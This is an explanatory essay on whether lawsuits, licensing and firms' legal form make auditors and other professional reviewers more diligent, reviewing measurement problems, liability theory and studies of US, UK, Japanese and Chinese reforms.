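# Do lawsuits and licences make professional reviewers more diligent?

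## What professional reviewers do and how their diligence is measured

A professional reviewer checks and approves other people's work, and third parties rely on that approval without repeating the check. Auditors, engineers who sign off designs and doctors who read scans are examples. Reviewers face legal and customary pressure to be careful, and researchers in accounting, economics and medicine have tried for decades to find out how much difference it makes. The answer matters to anyone designing a system of checks, including one in which people or software vet the output of AI systems.

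The auditor's task is the best documented. In March 2021 the Dutch practice of KPMG, one of the four large international audit firms, reported that the 2020 accounts of ING, a bank, gave "a true and fair view" of its finances. Francis (2022) reprints the core of the report in *Going Big, Going Small, Strategies for Researching Audit Quality*. W.G. Bakker's name appears below it as the engagement partner, the individual who leads an audit and answers for it. Bakker's team gathered evidence on whether the accounts, which ING had prepared itself, met the accounting standards. The hard part of that work is checking accruals, the entries that rest on estimates because the cash has not yet moved. A company that sells on credit, for instance, must estimate how much its customers will never pay. Across some 6,000 US-listed companies from 2000 to 2021, Francis put the median size of accruals at 67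 per cent of operating cash flow. Auditors must gather sufficient evidence under auditing standards, but each auditor judges how much is enough.

An engineer who approves the design of a footbridge checks drawings and calculations, often made by junior colleagues, to see whether each beam and joint can carry the loads in the building code. The engineer then applies a seal, the stamp and signature by which a licensed engineer takes personal responsibility for a design document. A radiologist examines a breast X-ray taken by a technician, decides whether a faint shadow calls for a biopsy, and writes a report that another doctor acts on. The radiologist fits the definition of a reviewer a little loosely, since there is no earlier claim that the breast is healthy to check. But both jobs involve searching for a rare defect and giving a verdict that someone else relies on.

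Most research on medical malpractice concerns doctors who treat patients, so it applies only partly to reviewers. A surgeon who cuts an artery causes the injury, whereas a reviewer, such as a radiologist who overlooks a tumour, fails to prevent harm. Treating doctors can also respond to the threat of a lawsuit by choosing a different treatment or refusing a risky patient, and reviewers have no close equivalent to these responses.

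Five pressures ought to keep reviewers careful. People who lose money or health because of an overlooked error can sue. Rules can require the individual reviewer to be named publicly, so that a failure is linked to a person as well as a firm. Clients can leave a reviewer whose reputation has suffered. Licensing laws bar people from practising without set education, examinations and experience, and let the authorities take away the right to practise. Inspectors can re-examine finished work, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does with audits of US-listed companies.

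### Why nobody can see diligence directly

Diligence here means the effort and skill that a reviewer puts into finding errors, as distinct from readiness to object. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo drew this distinction in 1981, when she defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounts and reports it. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) lists her definition as one of the two most cited. An auditor can quickly raise the probability of reporting by objecting more often, but raising the probability of discovery takes work.

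Reviewers can make two kinds of error. A missed failure, known in the audit literature as a Type II error, is approving something that later fails. A false alarm, or Type I error, is warning about something that turns out to be sound.

Diligence is hard for researchers to measure because a lazy reviewer is usually right. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, describe an auditor who does no work and issues a standard clean report. Serious misstatements are uncommon, so the report is probably correct, and to an outsider it looks the same as one based on months of work. They also describe a "measurability paradox". Judging whether an opinion is accurate requires knowing the true state of the accounts, and anyone who already knew that would not need the audit.

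Doxey and colleagues want to judge auditors by outcomes, arguing that the error rate across a whole population of audits reveals what can't be seen in a single audit. Regulators tend to prefer judging the process. Their international forum asks whether the auditor did the work that would have caught a misstatement, had one existed. This comes closer to measuring diligence as defined here, but most of the evidence needed is in confidential working papers, so researchers use substitutes.

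### The substitutes and their weaknesses

A restatement is a company's later correction of accounts that an auditor had approved. It is the nearest thing in auditing to a proven missed failure. Doxey and colleagues found that serious restatements eventually affected about 8.5 per cent of US public companies' accounts for 2005, and only 1 to 2 per cent in the most recent years up to 2022. They read this as a sign of very good auditing. (One of the four holds a professorship named after the audit firm Ernst & Young.)

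But a restatement requires someone to discover the error and admit it. Estimates of how much stays hidden vary widely. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, whose work Doxey and colleagues discuss, studied the former clients of Arthur Andersen, which came under unusual scrutiny after the audit firm collapsed. They concluded that 41 per cent of companies had been materially misstating their accounts before the reforms of 2002. Doxey and colleagues also discuss an estimate that between 2 and 22 per cent of chief executives misstate earnings each year. They doubt the high figures, and point out that PCAOB inspectors found 4,412 deficient audits between 2004 and 2021 but turned up only 233 restatements. That is a fair reply, although inspectors examine the auditor's work rather than redo the accounts. Rajgopal and colleagues note that managers and auditors sometimes have reasons to keep a known misstatement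 quiet. A greater threat of lawsuits could strengthen those reasons, so restatements might fall even if audits did not improve.

Abnormal accruals are the part of reported profit that neither cash flow nor normal business explains. To estimate them, a researcher typically takes all companies in an industry in a given year and fits a regression that predicts accruals from sales growth and the stock of buildings and equipment. The unexplained remainder counts as abnormal, and a large one suggests that managers have skewed their estimates. The measure is popular because it exists for nearly every listed company in every year. However, the remainder also includes legitimate accruals that the regression failed to predict, such as those from an unusual contract or a sudden expansion. It also mixes the auditor's work with the client's, since a scrupulous finance director produces small abnormal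 accruals under any auditor. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, call audit quality "inextricably intertwined" with the quality of the company's own reporting.

Two studies have checked these measures against more direct evidence about the audits. Rajgopal and colleagues read the complaints in 141 enforcement cases by the US securities regulator and 153 shareholder lawsuits against auditors, and coded what each auditor had allegedly done wrong. Restatements predicted all six of the most common allegations, including gathering too little evidence and lacking independence. Abnormal accruals predicted none. The test somewhat favours restatements, because a restatement gives lawyers a reason to sue, and the lawsuits settled, so no court established that the allegations were true. But Aobdia's *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit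 Quality?* reached a similar ranking by comparing fifteen academic measures with the confidential results of PCAOB inspections and of audit firms' internal inspections. Only restatements, audit fees and a client's tendency to report profits at or just above zero agreed with both sets of results, and five measures agreed with neither. In an earlier version, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, the public measures that did predict inspectors' findings together explained only 6 to 15 per cent of the variation. A study that finds no effect of liability on abnormal accruals may therefore have missed a real effect because the measure is too imprecise.

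Audit hours and fees measure what goes into an audit. Hours are the closest measure of effort, but most countries do not require firms to publish them, and they don't distinguish time spent tidying the file from time spent questioning the stock count. Effort also depends on expected scrutiny. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that teams in large firms can often predict which audits their own firm will inspect, and concentrate their work on those. Fees are easier to obtain but harder to interpret, because a higher fee may pay for more work or for the risk of being sued over a shaky client. Fees should therefore rise with liability whether firms do more work or only charge more for the risk.

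Another possible measure is the going-concern opinion, an auditor's warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns*, a data provider's review, counted 1,261 US companies that received one for fiscal 2020, or 17.9 per cent. The number of warnings is a poor measure of diligence. In the earlier version of his paper, Aobdia found that audits ending in a warning were more likely to be deficient. He suggested that auditors do less work once the warning has lowered their risk of a lawsuit, but acknowledged that failing companies also keep worse books. The accuracy of the warnings is more useful, because it is usually clear within a year whether a company has survived. But a warning about a company with a two-in-five chance of collapse counts as a false alarm if the company survives, even though the auditor's doubt was reasonable. A warning can also frighten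 lenders and help cause the failure it predicted. Failures are also rare, so the numbers are small.

In hospitals, the usual substitute measure is the number of adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the illness. Researchers find these events by having clinicians read a sample of patient files or by searching billing codes. Both methods depend on what staff wrote down, so a hospital that records its mistakes honestly can look worse than a careless one. Some injuries also happen despite faultless care. Adverse events mostly reflect treatment, so an overlooked tumour often doesn't appear in the data. For radiologists, researchers can instead count the cancers that appear soon after a clear scan and weigh them against the number of healthy patients called back for further tests. Engineers have far fewer failures to count, because bridges and buildings seldom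 collapse.

### Better detection or a lower threshold

Going-concern opinions have a great advantage over the other measures because they let a researcher count both the failures an auditor missed and the warnings it gave to companies that survived. Suppose an auditor reports on 1,000 distressed companies, of which 50 will fail within the year. At first it warns 25 of those 50, and also 20 of the 950 that will survive. After a new law makes auditors easier to sue, it warns 35 of the 50, so missed failures drop from 25 to 15. To judge whether the auditor has become better at telling weak companies from doomed ones, the researcher also needs to know how many of the 950 survivors it warned under the new law.

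| Invented figures | Before the law | After, false alarms steady | After, false alarms up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing companies warned (of 50) | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Missed failures | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| False alarms (of 950 survivors) | 20 | 20 | 62 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The last row comes from signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals. Imagine that the auditor's examination gives each company a score for how worrying it looks. Companies that will fail score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, and the auditor warns every company above some threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, on the assumption that both sets of scores follow a bell curve of the same width. One obtains it by converting each warning rate into a position on the standard bell curve and subtracting:

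d′ = z(share of failing companies warned) − z(share of survivors warned)

Before the law, the auditor warns 50 per cent of failing companies (a z-score of 0) and 2.1 per cent of survivors (−2.03), so d′, the difference between the two z-scores, is 2.03. After the law, the auditor warns 70 per cent of failing companies (0.52). If false alarms stay at 20, d′ rises to about 2.56, and the auditor must have learned something more about the companies. If false alarms rise to 62, or 6.5 per cent of survivors, their z-score becomes −1.51 and d′ is 2.04, almost unchanged. In that case the auditor is no better at telling failing companies from survivors and has only lowered the threshold for warning.

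A lower threshold can do more good than harm, depending on how harmful each kind of error is. In the example, it warns the creditors of ten more failing companies but also casts doubt on 42 more healthy ones. Even so, lowering the threshold is different from being more diligent, and liability can lead reviewers to do a lot of it, by giving warnings or ordering tests that mainly protect themselves.

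Real figures are similar to the invented ones. Chang (2026), in *Does Litigation Experience Improve Audit Partners’ Audit Quality?*, examined audits of distressed public companies in Taiwan from 1999 to 2023. Auditors had given no warning in 132 of the 233 cases where the company failed the following year (57 per cent), and had warned in 780 of the 27,888 cases where it survived (3 per cent). These rates give a d′ of about 1.7. Chang uses the same two errors to test whether a lawsuit makes an auditor more cautious, which would reduce missed failures but increase false alarms, or whether the auditor learns from it, which would reduce both.

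Published error rates need careful reading because researchers divide by different totals. *There's No Place Like Home*, an accounting paper, cites older studies in which only 10 per cent of US companies with a going-concern opinion filed for bankruptcy within a year, and describes this as a 90 per cent Type I error rate. That rate is a share of warnings, whereas the Taiwanese 3 per cent is a share of survivors. The two are compatible when survivors outnumber failures by more than a hundred to one. In Taiwan, 780 of the 881 warnings, nearly nine in ten, also went to companies that survived. Small samples of failures are a harder problem. Even the hypothetical increase from 25 to 35 warnings in 50 failures is only about twice its standard error, which is close to the minimum that researchers accept as more than chance.

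### Telling the effect of a rule from everything else

Even a good measure of diligence doesn't show why diligence changed. If restatements fall in the year after a new liability law, the law may be the cause, but so may a calmer economy or better accounting software. Most of the stronger studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a new rule with the change in a similar group that wasn't. Suppose, in another invented example, that restatements fall from 6 to 4 per cent of companies where the law applies and from 6 to 5 per cent elsewhere. The estimated effect of the law is then a fall of one percentage point, because the other point of the decline also occurred where the law didn't apply.

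Adding a comparison group can make an apparent effect disappear. When the PCAOB began to require the names of engagement partners in 2017, several measures of audit quality improved from the year before. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared this change with the change at companies that had already disclosed their partners' names, and at companies whose auditors had signed just before the deadline. For eight of nine measures, they no longer found a statistically significant effect. The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, which nobody can fully test. It also needs a comparison group that the rule does not affect. This is hard to guarantee when the same national audit firms work on both sides of a state line, because they may change their habits everywhere at once.

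## How a missed error turns into a cost for the reviewer

Economists explain liability as a way to make people pay for the harm their carelessness does to others. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the theory, starts with someone who can spend an amount x on care, in money or effort. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. If an accident does harm H, the total cost to society is x + p(x)H. The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. Beyond x*, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

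When a reviewer misses a failure, the loss, H, falls on investors, patients or the people on a bridge, not on the reviewer. A self-interested reviewer minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of a miss at that level of care, and L is the cost the reviewer can personally expect from a miss. If L equals H, this sum is the same as society's, x + p(x)H, and the reviewer takes as much care as society would want. If L is smaller, the reviewer stops looking too soon. Deterrence, the effect of an expected penalty on behaviour before any harm occurs, therefore depends on how far L falls short of H.

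In an invented example, a reviewer misses an error that later comes to light and costs other people $10m. One such miss in ten leads to a claim against the reviewer, and half of those claims end in a payment of $4m. Insurers and colleagues cover 95 per cent of the payment, so the reviewer pays $200,000. The reviewer's expected cost, L, is then 10% × 50% × $200,000 = $10,000, a thousandth of the harm.

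Suppose also that the chance of a miss starts at 10 per cent, and that each extra check costs the reviewer $20,000 and halves the remaining chance. The first check lowers the chance by 5 percentage points, which saves others an expected $500,000 and the reviewer an expected $500.

| Invented figures | Chance of a miss afterwards | Expected saving to others | Expected saving to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
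| First check | 5% | $500,000 | $500 |
| Second | 2.5% | $250,000 | $250 |
| Third | 1.25% | $125,000 | $125 |
| Fourth | 0.63% | $62,500 | $63 |
| Fifth | 0.31% | $31,250 | $31 |
| Sixth | 0.16% | $15,625 | $16 |

Five checks would be best for society, because the fifth saves others more than its $20,000 cost and the sixth doesn't. Fear of damages alone wouldn't persuade this reviewer to do even one. L would have to rise fortyfold, to $400,000, before the first check paid for itself, and to $6.4m before all five did. Real reviewers do far more checking than this, because clients pay for much of it and reviewers also have a reputation and a licence to protect. The example shows only what damages add to those other motives.

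### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, someone who causes an accident pays for the harm however careful they were. If the damages equal H, the injurer's costs are the same as society's and the injurer chooses x*. Under the negligence rule, the injurer pays only if they took less than due care, the standard set by the court. Shavell notes that negligence is the dominant rule, and that courts mainly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

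A negligence rule also leads reviewers to choose x* if the court sets due care at that level. A reviewer who has done all five checks has spent $100,000 and owes nothing if an error slips through. A reviewer who stopped at four has spent $80,000 and has a 0.625 per cent chance of owing $10m, an expected cost of $62,500. The fifth check costs $20,000 and removes that expected cost entirely. Because liability drops to zero at the standard, damages can be well below the full harm and still lead reviewers to choose x*. On these figures, damages above $3.2m make five checks the cheapest choice under negligence, whereas strict liability requires damages above $6.4m.

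That advantage depends on a well-informed court, because applying the negligence rule properly means working out the ideal level of care and observing what the injurer did. Shavell points out that a court can't include in its standard any part of care that it can't observe, so the injurer has no legal reason to supply it. His example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Reviewing involves a lot of this kind of care. A court can count the invoices an auditor sampled, but it can't tell whether anyone thought hard about the odd ones. Strict liability would reward auditors for thinking hard, because doing so makes misses rarer.

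A negligence rule also lets people do too much of a risky activity, since a careful injurer doesn't pay for the harm that care fails to prevent. For an auditor, this could mean taking on too many risky clients. The basic model fits less well here, because it assumes that injurer and victim have no contract with each other. An auditor has a contract with the company, though not with most of its investors, and can charge more for a risky audit.

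A lax legal standard can even reduce effort. Rothenberg (2015), in *Auditor Reputation Concerns, Legal Liability, and Standards*, modelled an auditor who wants to keep a good name with clients and can also be liable for negligence. When the standard was lax, liability could weaken the auditor's concern for reputation, making effort lower than with no liability at all. This result is theoretical, but it means that adding a legal penalty to a reviewer's other motives may not help.

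### When the reviewer cannot predict the court

Legal standards often use words like "reasonable", so a reviewer has to guess how a court will apply them. Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, that this uncertainty can lead people to take too little care or too much. They analysed the problem in terms of harmful conduct, but it is easy to restate in terms of care.

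Let q(x) be the chance that a court would judge care x insufficient, and let damages equal the full harm H. The reviewer now minimises x + q(x)p(x)H. Extra care has two benefits. It makes a miss less likely, but that benefit shrinks to a fraction q of its full size, because the court might have cleared the reviewer anyway. It also lowers q, and with it the chance of paying for accidents that even ideal care would not have prevented. At x*, another dollar of care prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. The reviewer therefore goes beyond x* if

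−q′(x*) p(x*) H > 1 − q(x*)

and stops short of it if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is the expected damages avoided by looking better in court, and the right side is the chance of escaping liability in any case.

Both results can occur in the example with the six checks. If courts find reviewers negligent 30 per cent of the time whatever they did, the third check saves the reviewer $37,500 in expected damages and the fourth only $18,750, so the reviewer stops after three. Suppose instead that a reviewer who has done five checks still has an 80 per cent chance of losing in court, but a sixth would reduce it to 10 per cent. The sixth check then saves the reviewer about $23,400 but saves others only about $15,600, so the reviewer does one check too many.

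Calfee and Craswell warned that raising penalties to make up for rare punishment can set them too high. The traditional advice is to divide the harm by the probability of punishment, so that an injurer who pays one time in ten pays ten times as much. They found that this produces the right level of care if damages cover only the additional harm from falling below the standard. If a negligent injurer pays for the whole accident, the right multiplier is always smaller and can be less than one.

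### From a miss to a lawsuit

A reviewer pays damages for a missed error only if someone discovers it. If half of the misses in the example were never discovered, L per miss would fall from $10,000 to $5,000.

Even when investors sue over alleged failures in a company's financial reporting, they rarely blame the auditor. Lennox and Li (2020) reached this conclusion in *When Are Audit Firms Sued for Financial Reporting Failures*, which examined a large sample of such lawsuits. They also found no significant relation between restatements and the likelihood of a suit against the auditor. The type of accounting problem alleged mattered much more.

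Every company in the sample was already being sued, and a restatement may well have helped to provoke the suit. The finding concerns only whether the lawyers then add the auditor as a defendant. A restatement also doesn't prove negligence, since a skilled fraudster can deceive a careful auditor. An auditor who thinks about the risk of a suit has little reason to assume that investors will sue the auditor whenever a client restates.

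Lawyers were also 7.1 per cent less likely to name an audit firm as a co-defendant if it was one of the largest international firms. When they did name one, it contributed significantly more to the settlement than a smaller firm did. For a large firm, the lower probability of being named reduces L, while the larger payment increases it.

Medicine has a similar gap between errors and claims. Hyman and Silver (2005), in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, reviewed the evidence on malpractice suits and concluded that liability puts too little pressure on hospitals and doctors, mainly because injured patients rarely bring claims. They also rejected the common complaint that most suits are baseless. Researchers broadly agree, they wrote, that patients' lawyers screen cases carefully and mainly bring those with serious injuries and evidence of poor care. Hyman and Silver are law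 professors who argue for keeping malpractice liability, and most of their evidence concerns treating doctors.

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose that negligent care injures 1,000 patients and 30 of them claim, while another ten claims come from patients whose doctors did nothing wrong. Three-quarters of the claims are then justified, but 97 per cent of the patients injured by negligence never claim. The first figure matters to a legislator worried about baseless suits. The second matters more for deterrence, because a doctor deciding how much care to take needs to know how often carelessness leads to a claim.

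### Whether careful work protects the reviewer

Damages encourage care only if careful reviewers pay less than careless ones. If both are equally likely to be sued, the risk of a suit makes it more expensive to be a reviewer but gives reviewers no reason to check more carefully.

Peecher and Zhou (2025), in *Why Auditors Need to Think Like Litigators for Risk Management*, report on their team's interviews with 39 lawyers, trial consultants and expert witnesses, who had an average of 31 years' experience of lawsuits over audits. They warn auditors that even an audit that follows every standard can end in court. Plaintiffs' lawyers prefer to argue, simply and emotionally, that the company lost millions, so the auditor should have caught the problem. That argument works on jurors who think an audit guarantees that the accounts are right. The defence has to teach the jury what auditing standards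 require, which takes time and may fail. These are the impressions of people who work on disputed audits, so we can't tell from them how often a careful auditor loses.

*How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) starts from evidence that judges also assess auditors' effort with hindsight. Once someone knows that a company has collapsed, the warning signs look more obvious than they did to the auditor beforehand.

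Judging reviewers with hindsight is unfair to the careful ones, but it doesn't remove the incentive to be careful. A court that blamed the reviewer after every missed failure would in effect apply strict liability, and the reviewer would still benefit from taking care because failures would be rarer. But the reviewer would lose the extra incentive of escaping liability by meeting the standard. In the example with the six checks, damages would then have to reach $6.4m to have the same effect as $3.2m in a court that judges care accurately.

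The incentive to search for errors weakens more when blame depends on something other than that search. In *How Management Disclosure and Auditor Disclosure Affect Auditor Liability*, Owens, Saunders and colleagues (2024) ran experiments about an auditor who issued no going-concern opinion on a company that later failed. Participants blamed the auditor more if the company's managers had themselves disclosed substantial doubt about its survival. They blamed the auditor less if the audit report had discussed the company's prospects as a critical audit matter, a passage that describes an especially difficult judgement. Such a passage may be useful to investors, but an auditor can write it without discovering anything new.

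Peecher and Zhou similarly suggest that auditors consider where a trial would take place before accepting a client, because educated jurors with business experience are less easily swayed. They also suggest that auditors write their working papers with a future lawsuit in mind. Clearer papers may help the next person who checks the audit. But choosing clients by their likely jury only lowers the chance of losing in court (Calfee and Craswell's q), without helping auditors catch more errors, so p stays the same.

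### Who ends up paying

A reviewer can't pay more than they own. Someone with $2m who could cause a $10m loss risks at most $2m of their own money, and so takes correspondingly less care. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) includes this limit in a model of the audit market. In the model, a client pays for the information an audit provides and for a claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit proves substandard. That claim resembles an option because it pays out only if things go wrong, so part of the audit fee is a kind of insurance premium. The claim is worth more against a richer auditor.

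The limit on wealth keeps L below H, but another legal rule can raise L. Under joint and several liability, a plaintiff can collect the entire damages from any one of the parties at fault. *Auditors liability conundrum*, an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives an example. A court finds an employee 80 per cent responsible for a fraud, a software company 10 per cent because a control failed, and the auditor 10 per cent for not spotting the fraud. If the employee can't pay and the software company no longer exists, the auditor has to cover the whole loss, which is ten times its own share. This gives auditors more reason to take care, but the amount they pay depends on the other defendants' wealth, which they can't control.

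Insurance can then reduce what the reviewer pays. Under the traditional partnership, according to an article from HKICPA, the Hong Kong accountants' institute, the insurer pays first. If that isn't enough, the plaintiff takes the firm's assets, and only then can pursue the partners' homes and savings. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, note that the English institute required every audit firm to have cover of at least £1.5m. If an error costs less than the cover, the engagement partner may lose little beyond the part of the claim that the policy excludes.

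An insurer could restore the incentive by charging careless firms more, as long as it could tell which firms were careless. British experience suggests that this was difficult. Lennox and Li cite figures from the English institute showing that the six largest audit firms had three open claims in 1983 and 627 in 1993. Over the same period, the average of the three largest claims rose from the equivalent of £38.9m to £487m. Insurers found that they could no longer predict from past data what they would have to pay, so they could hardly offer accurate discounts for diligence. They became reluctant to cover auditors at all, particularly the largest firms.

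For large firms, the danger comes from damages that exceed their insurance cover. In 2006, the consultancy London Economics estimated that an award of €200m to €400m could bring down one of the four largest firms in the UK, and that €30m to €40m could bring down a smaller one. Awards of this size threaten every partner, including those who had nothing to do with the audit. Partners therefore have a reason to monitor one another and to pay for training and internal inspections, even if the engagement partner's own share of the damages is small.

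### Shielding partners' personal assets

Several countries have changed how much of this cost partners can bear personally, so researchers can test whether this personal exposure matters. The changes involved three legal forms.

| Legal form of the audit firm | Personal wealth of the negligent partner | Personal wealth of the other partners |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited partnership | Exposed | Exposed |
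| Limited liability partnership (LLP) | Exposed | Protected |
| Limited company | Protected | Protected |

Under all three, the plaintiff can take the money that partners have invested in the firm. Lennox and Li illustrate the difference with a firm that has assets of $50m and loses a suit for $150m. In an unlimited partnership, the partners lose the $50m and up to $100m of their own money. In an LLP, they lose the $50m, but only the negligent partner loses personal wealth.

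In theory, switching from an unlimited partnership to an LLP could make audits better or worse. Partners have less reason to check their colleagues' work, because a colleague's mistake no longer puts their homes at risk. But they have more reason to be careful with their own audits, because careful work now protects their assets, which they could previously have lost through someone else's negligence.

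The UK allowed audit firms to become limited liability partnerships from 2001. Lennox and Li followed 95 firms from 1999 to 2008, of which 38 switched and 57 kept unlimited liability, and compared the change in the two groups across 392,987 audits. They found that switching did not significantly change how often auditors issued modified opinions, meaning any report other than a clean one. Abnormal accruals also did not change in the 60,968 audits for which they could calculate them, and audit fees stayed about the same. The firms that switched did shift towards publicly traded clients, which carry a greater risk of lawsuits. This matches the concern in Shavell's model about how much risky activity people take on, as distinct from how carefully they do it.

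The British study is large, but it has limits as a test of diligence. Only 2.7 per cent of the audits were of publicly traded companies, where a lawsuit is most likely. The firms chose whether to switch, and larger firms with riskier clients were keener to switch. A modest change in audit quality could also have occurred without showing up in abnormal accruals.

Japan introduced the same option in 2008. *Legal liability, audit manpower allocation and audit quality* (Chi and Pan, 2021) had more detailed staffing data than the British study, because listed companies in Japan disclose how many people worked on their audit. In 22,357 annual audits from 2005 to 2017, the number of licensed accountants on the team rose by about 10 per cent after a firm switched to an LLP, and the fee rose by about 9 per cent. The number of partners signing each audit fell by just under 2 per cent. Chi and Pan suggest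 that partners took on fewer audits and put more qualified people on each, since those who sign remain fully liable and can no longer count on colleagues to share the loss. Modified opinions and abnormal accruals didn't change.

So the Japanese firms used more skilled labour, but the usual measures of quality showed no benefit. Either the extra work found little, or the measures were too crude to detect what it found. The increase in staff is also uncertain. Only three audit firms in the sample were LLPs in 2009 and seven in 2017, although they audited about half of the companies over the whole period. Anything else that changed at those few firms would look like an effect of the new legal form. Chi and Pan's tests also allow for similarities between audits of the same client but not between audits by the same firm, which probably makes the result look more precise than it is.

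In China, the results were different. Firth, Mo and Wong (2011), in *Auditors' organizational form, legal liability, and reporting conservatism*, studied 5,007 audits of listed companies from 2000 to 2004. Unlimited partnerships did 17 per cent of the audits and limited companies did the rest. The partnerships were more likely to issue modified opinions because they issued more going-concern opinions on companies in financial distress, while there was no significant difference among healthier companies. Firth and colleagues also looked at 14 audit firms that changed from partnerships into limited companies. After the change, these firms were less likely to give modified opinions to the clients they had kept.

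Modified opinions measure how readily auditors object, and Firth and colleagues describe their result as a change in conservatism. They did not count how many of the companies that received a warning went on to fail, so the partnerships may have detected more trouble or only warned more freely. *Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010), which covers the same years, comes closer to counting missed failures. It reports that fraudulent accounts were more likely among clients of audit firms that were limited companies. This could still be because dishonest managers avoided auditors with more to lose.

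Lennox and Li offer two explanations for the contrast with their own result. The first is the legal form. A British or Japanese LLP protects the negligent partner's colleagues but leaves that partner's personal wealth exposed, so L for the person who leads the audit stays the same or rises. A Chinese limited company protected the negligent partner as well, so L fell for the person who decided how hard to look. The minimum capital for such a firm to audit listed companies was 2m yuan, less than $300,000, which could leave its partners with little to lose. The second explanation is that Chinese institutions were weaker, so auditors had less reason to be careful once their personal wealth was protected. Insurance was also less common in China, so partners would have paid more of any award themselves.

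A later Chinese reform helps separate the two explanations because it changed the legal form within one country. From 2010, the government required audit firms that were limited companies to become LLPs, which exposed negligent partners' personal wealth again. According to *Legal liability, Government intervention, and auditor behavior*, auditors then issued more modified opinions and more going-concern opinions, allowed their clients less room to manipulate earnings, and charged higher fees. Firth and colleagues had found the opposite effect when partners gained protection, as one would expect if the negligent partner's own exposure drives the change. However, every firm had to switch, so there was no lasting comparison group of similar Chinese firms that kept the old form.

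## Audit quality when the law made auditors easier or harder to sue

An audit firm's legal form determines which partners pay when the firm loses a lawsuit. Legislatures and courts have changed how easily outsiders can sue the firm and how much they can recover. Most research on these changes concerns the United States, where auditors' exposure to lawsuits has both fallen and risen since the early 1990s. If the risk of being sued makes auditors more diligent, audit quality should have risen and fallen with that exposure.

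### The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995

In December 1995 the US Congress passed a law that made it harder for shareholders to bring class actions, in which one suit covers everyone who lost money on a company's shares. The law also replaced joint and several liability with proportionate liability for most defendants, so an audit firm would usually owe only its own share of a loss, even if the other defendants couldn't pay theirs.

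*Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) examined the audit reports of 383 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. After the 1995 Reform Act, auditors were less likely to have warned of possible failure by issuing a going-concern opinion before the bankruptcy. The study allowed for each company's size and financial stress, whether it had defaulted on its debts, and the delays before the audit report and the bankruptcy filing. *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001), a summary for practising accountants, links the drop in warnings to bankrupt companies with low levels of financial stress, where auditors had more leeway in choosing an opinion.

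Auditors may have given fewer warnings because they searched less hard for trouble that was not obvious, or because they saw the same trouble as before but needed stronger evidence to report it. The sample contains only companies that failed, so it can't separate these explanations. If auditors also gave fewer warnings to companies that survived, they may only have raised their threshold for giving one.

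Auditors also seem to have given managers more freedom with accounting estimates. Lee and Mande (2003), in *The Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*, compared the accruals of 2,600 companies in the three years before the Act with those in the three years after it. Abnormal accruals that increased profit rose among clients of the Big 6, then the six largest audit firms, but not among clients of smaller firms. This fits the change in the law, because large firms had the most money for a plaintiff to collect under joint and several liability and so gained the most from its removal.

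The Act applied to all listed companies at once, so there is no unaffected comparison group. Comparing large and small audit firms partly makes up for this. A general change in the economy would probably have affected both sets of clients, although not necessarily equally, because large audit firms have larger clients. A more serious problem is that the Act protected company managers as well as auditors. Managers who worried less about shareholder lawsuits could choose more flattering estimates, and more of these would get past an auditor who worked as hard as before.

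### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and elsewhere. The Act gave investors more time to sue over securities fraud, but most of its provisions on auditors concerned regulation, including the creation of the PCAOB. It is therefore a weaker test of how lawsuits affect auditors than the 1995 Act.

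Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005), in *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions*, studied 226 financially stressed companies that entered bankruptcy from 2000 to 2003. They found that auditors were more likely to have warned about these companies after December 2001 than before. The US economy was recovering from a recession in the later period, so the researchers added 93 companies that had gone bankrupt in 1991 and 1992, during an earlier recovery. Auditors had warned about those companies less often than they did after December 2001. To separate changes in the companies from changes in the auditors, the researchers in effect estimated how often auditors with their old habits would have warned about the later companies. They concluded that the auditors' own decisions had changed.

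The dividing line in that study is the month Enron filed for bankruptcy, more than seven months before the Act became law, so some of the Act's apparent effect could be a reaction to the scandal. Later data also suggest this. Read and Feldmann (2010), in *Auditor Conservatism after Enron*, extended the count to 565 companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2008. The share that had received a warning within the previous twelve months rose sharply in 2002 and 2003, then declined to its pre-Enron level even though the Act remained in force.

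Warnings also rose during the financial crisis, without a comparable new liability law. *The Global Financial Crisis*, a study of stressed companies that went bankrupt between 2004 and 2010, found that auditors became significantly more likely to warn after the crisis began. Rickling and a colleague studied 305 bankruptcies from 2008 to 2014 and found that warnings rose in the same way and then declined. Auditors faced public criticism in both periods, and the pattern suggests that they warn more readily while the criticism lasts. Fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason, since a jury that has just read about Enron is likely to be less forgiving. But these studies can't show how much of the increase came from the law.

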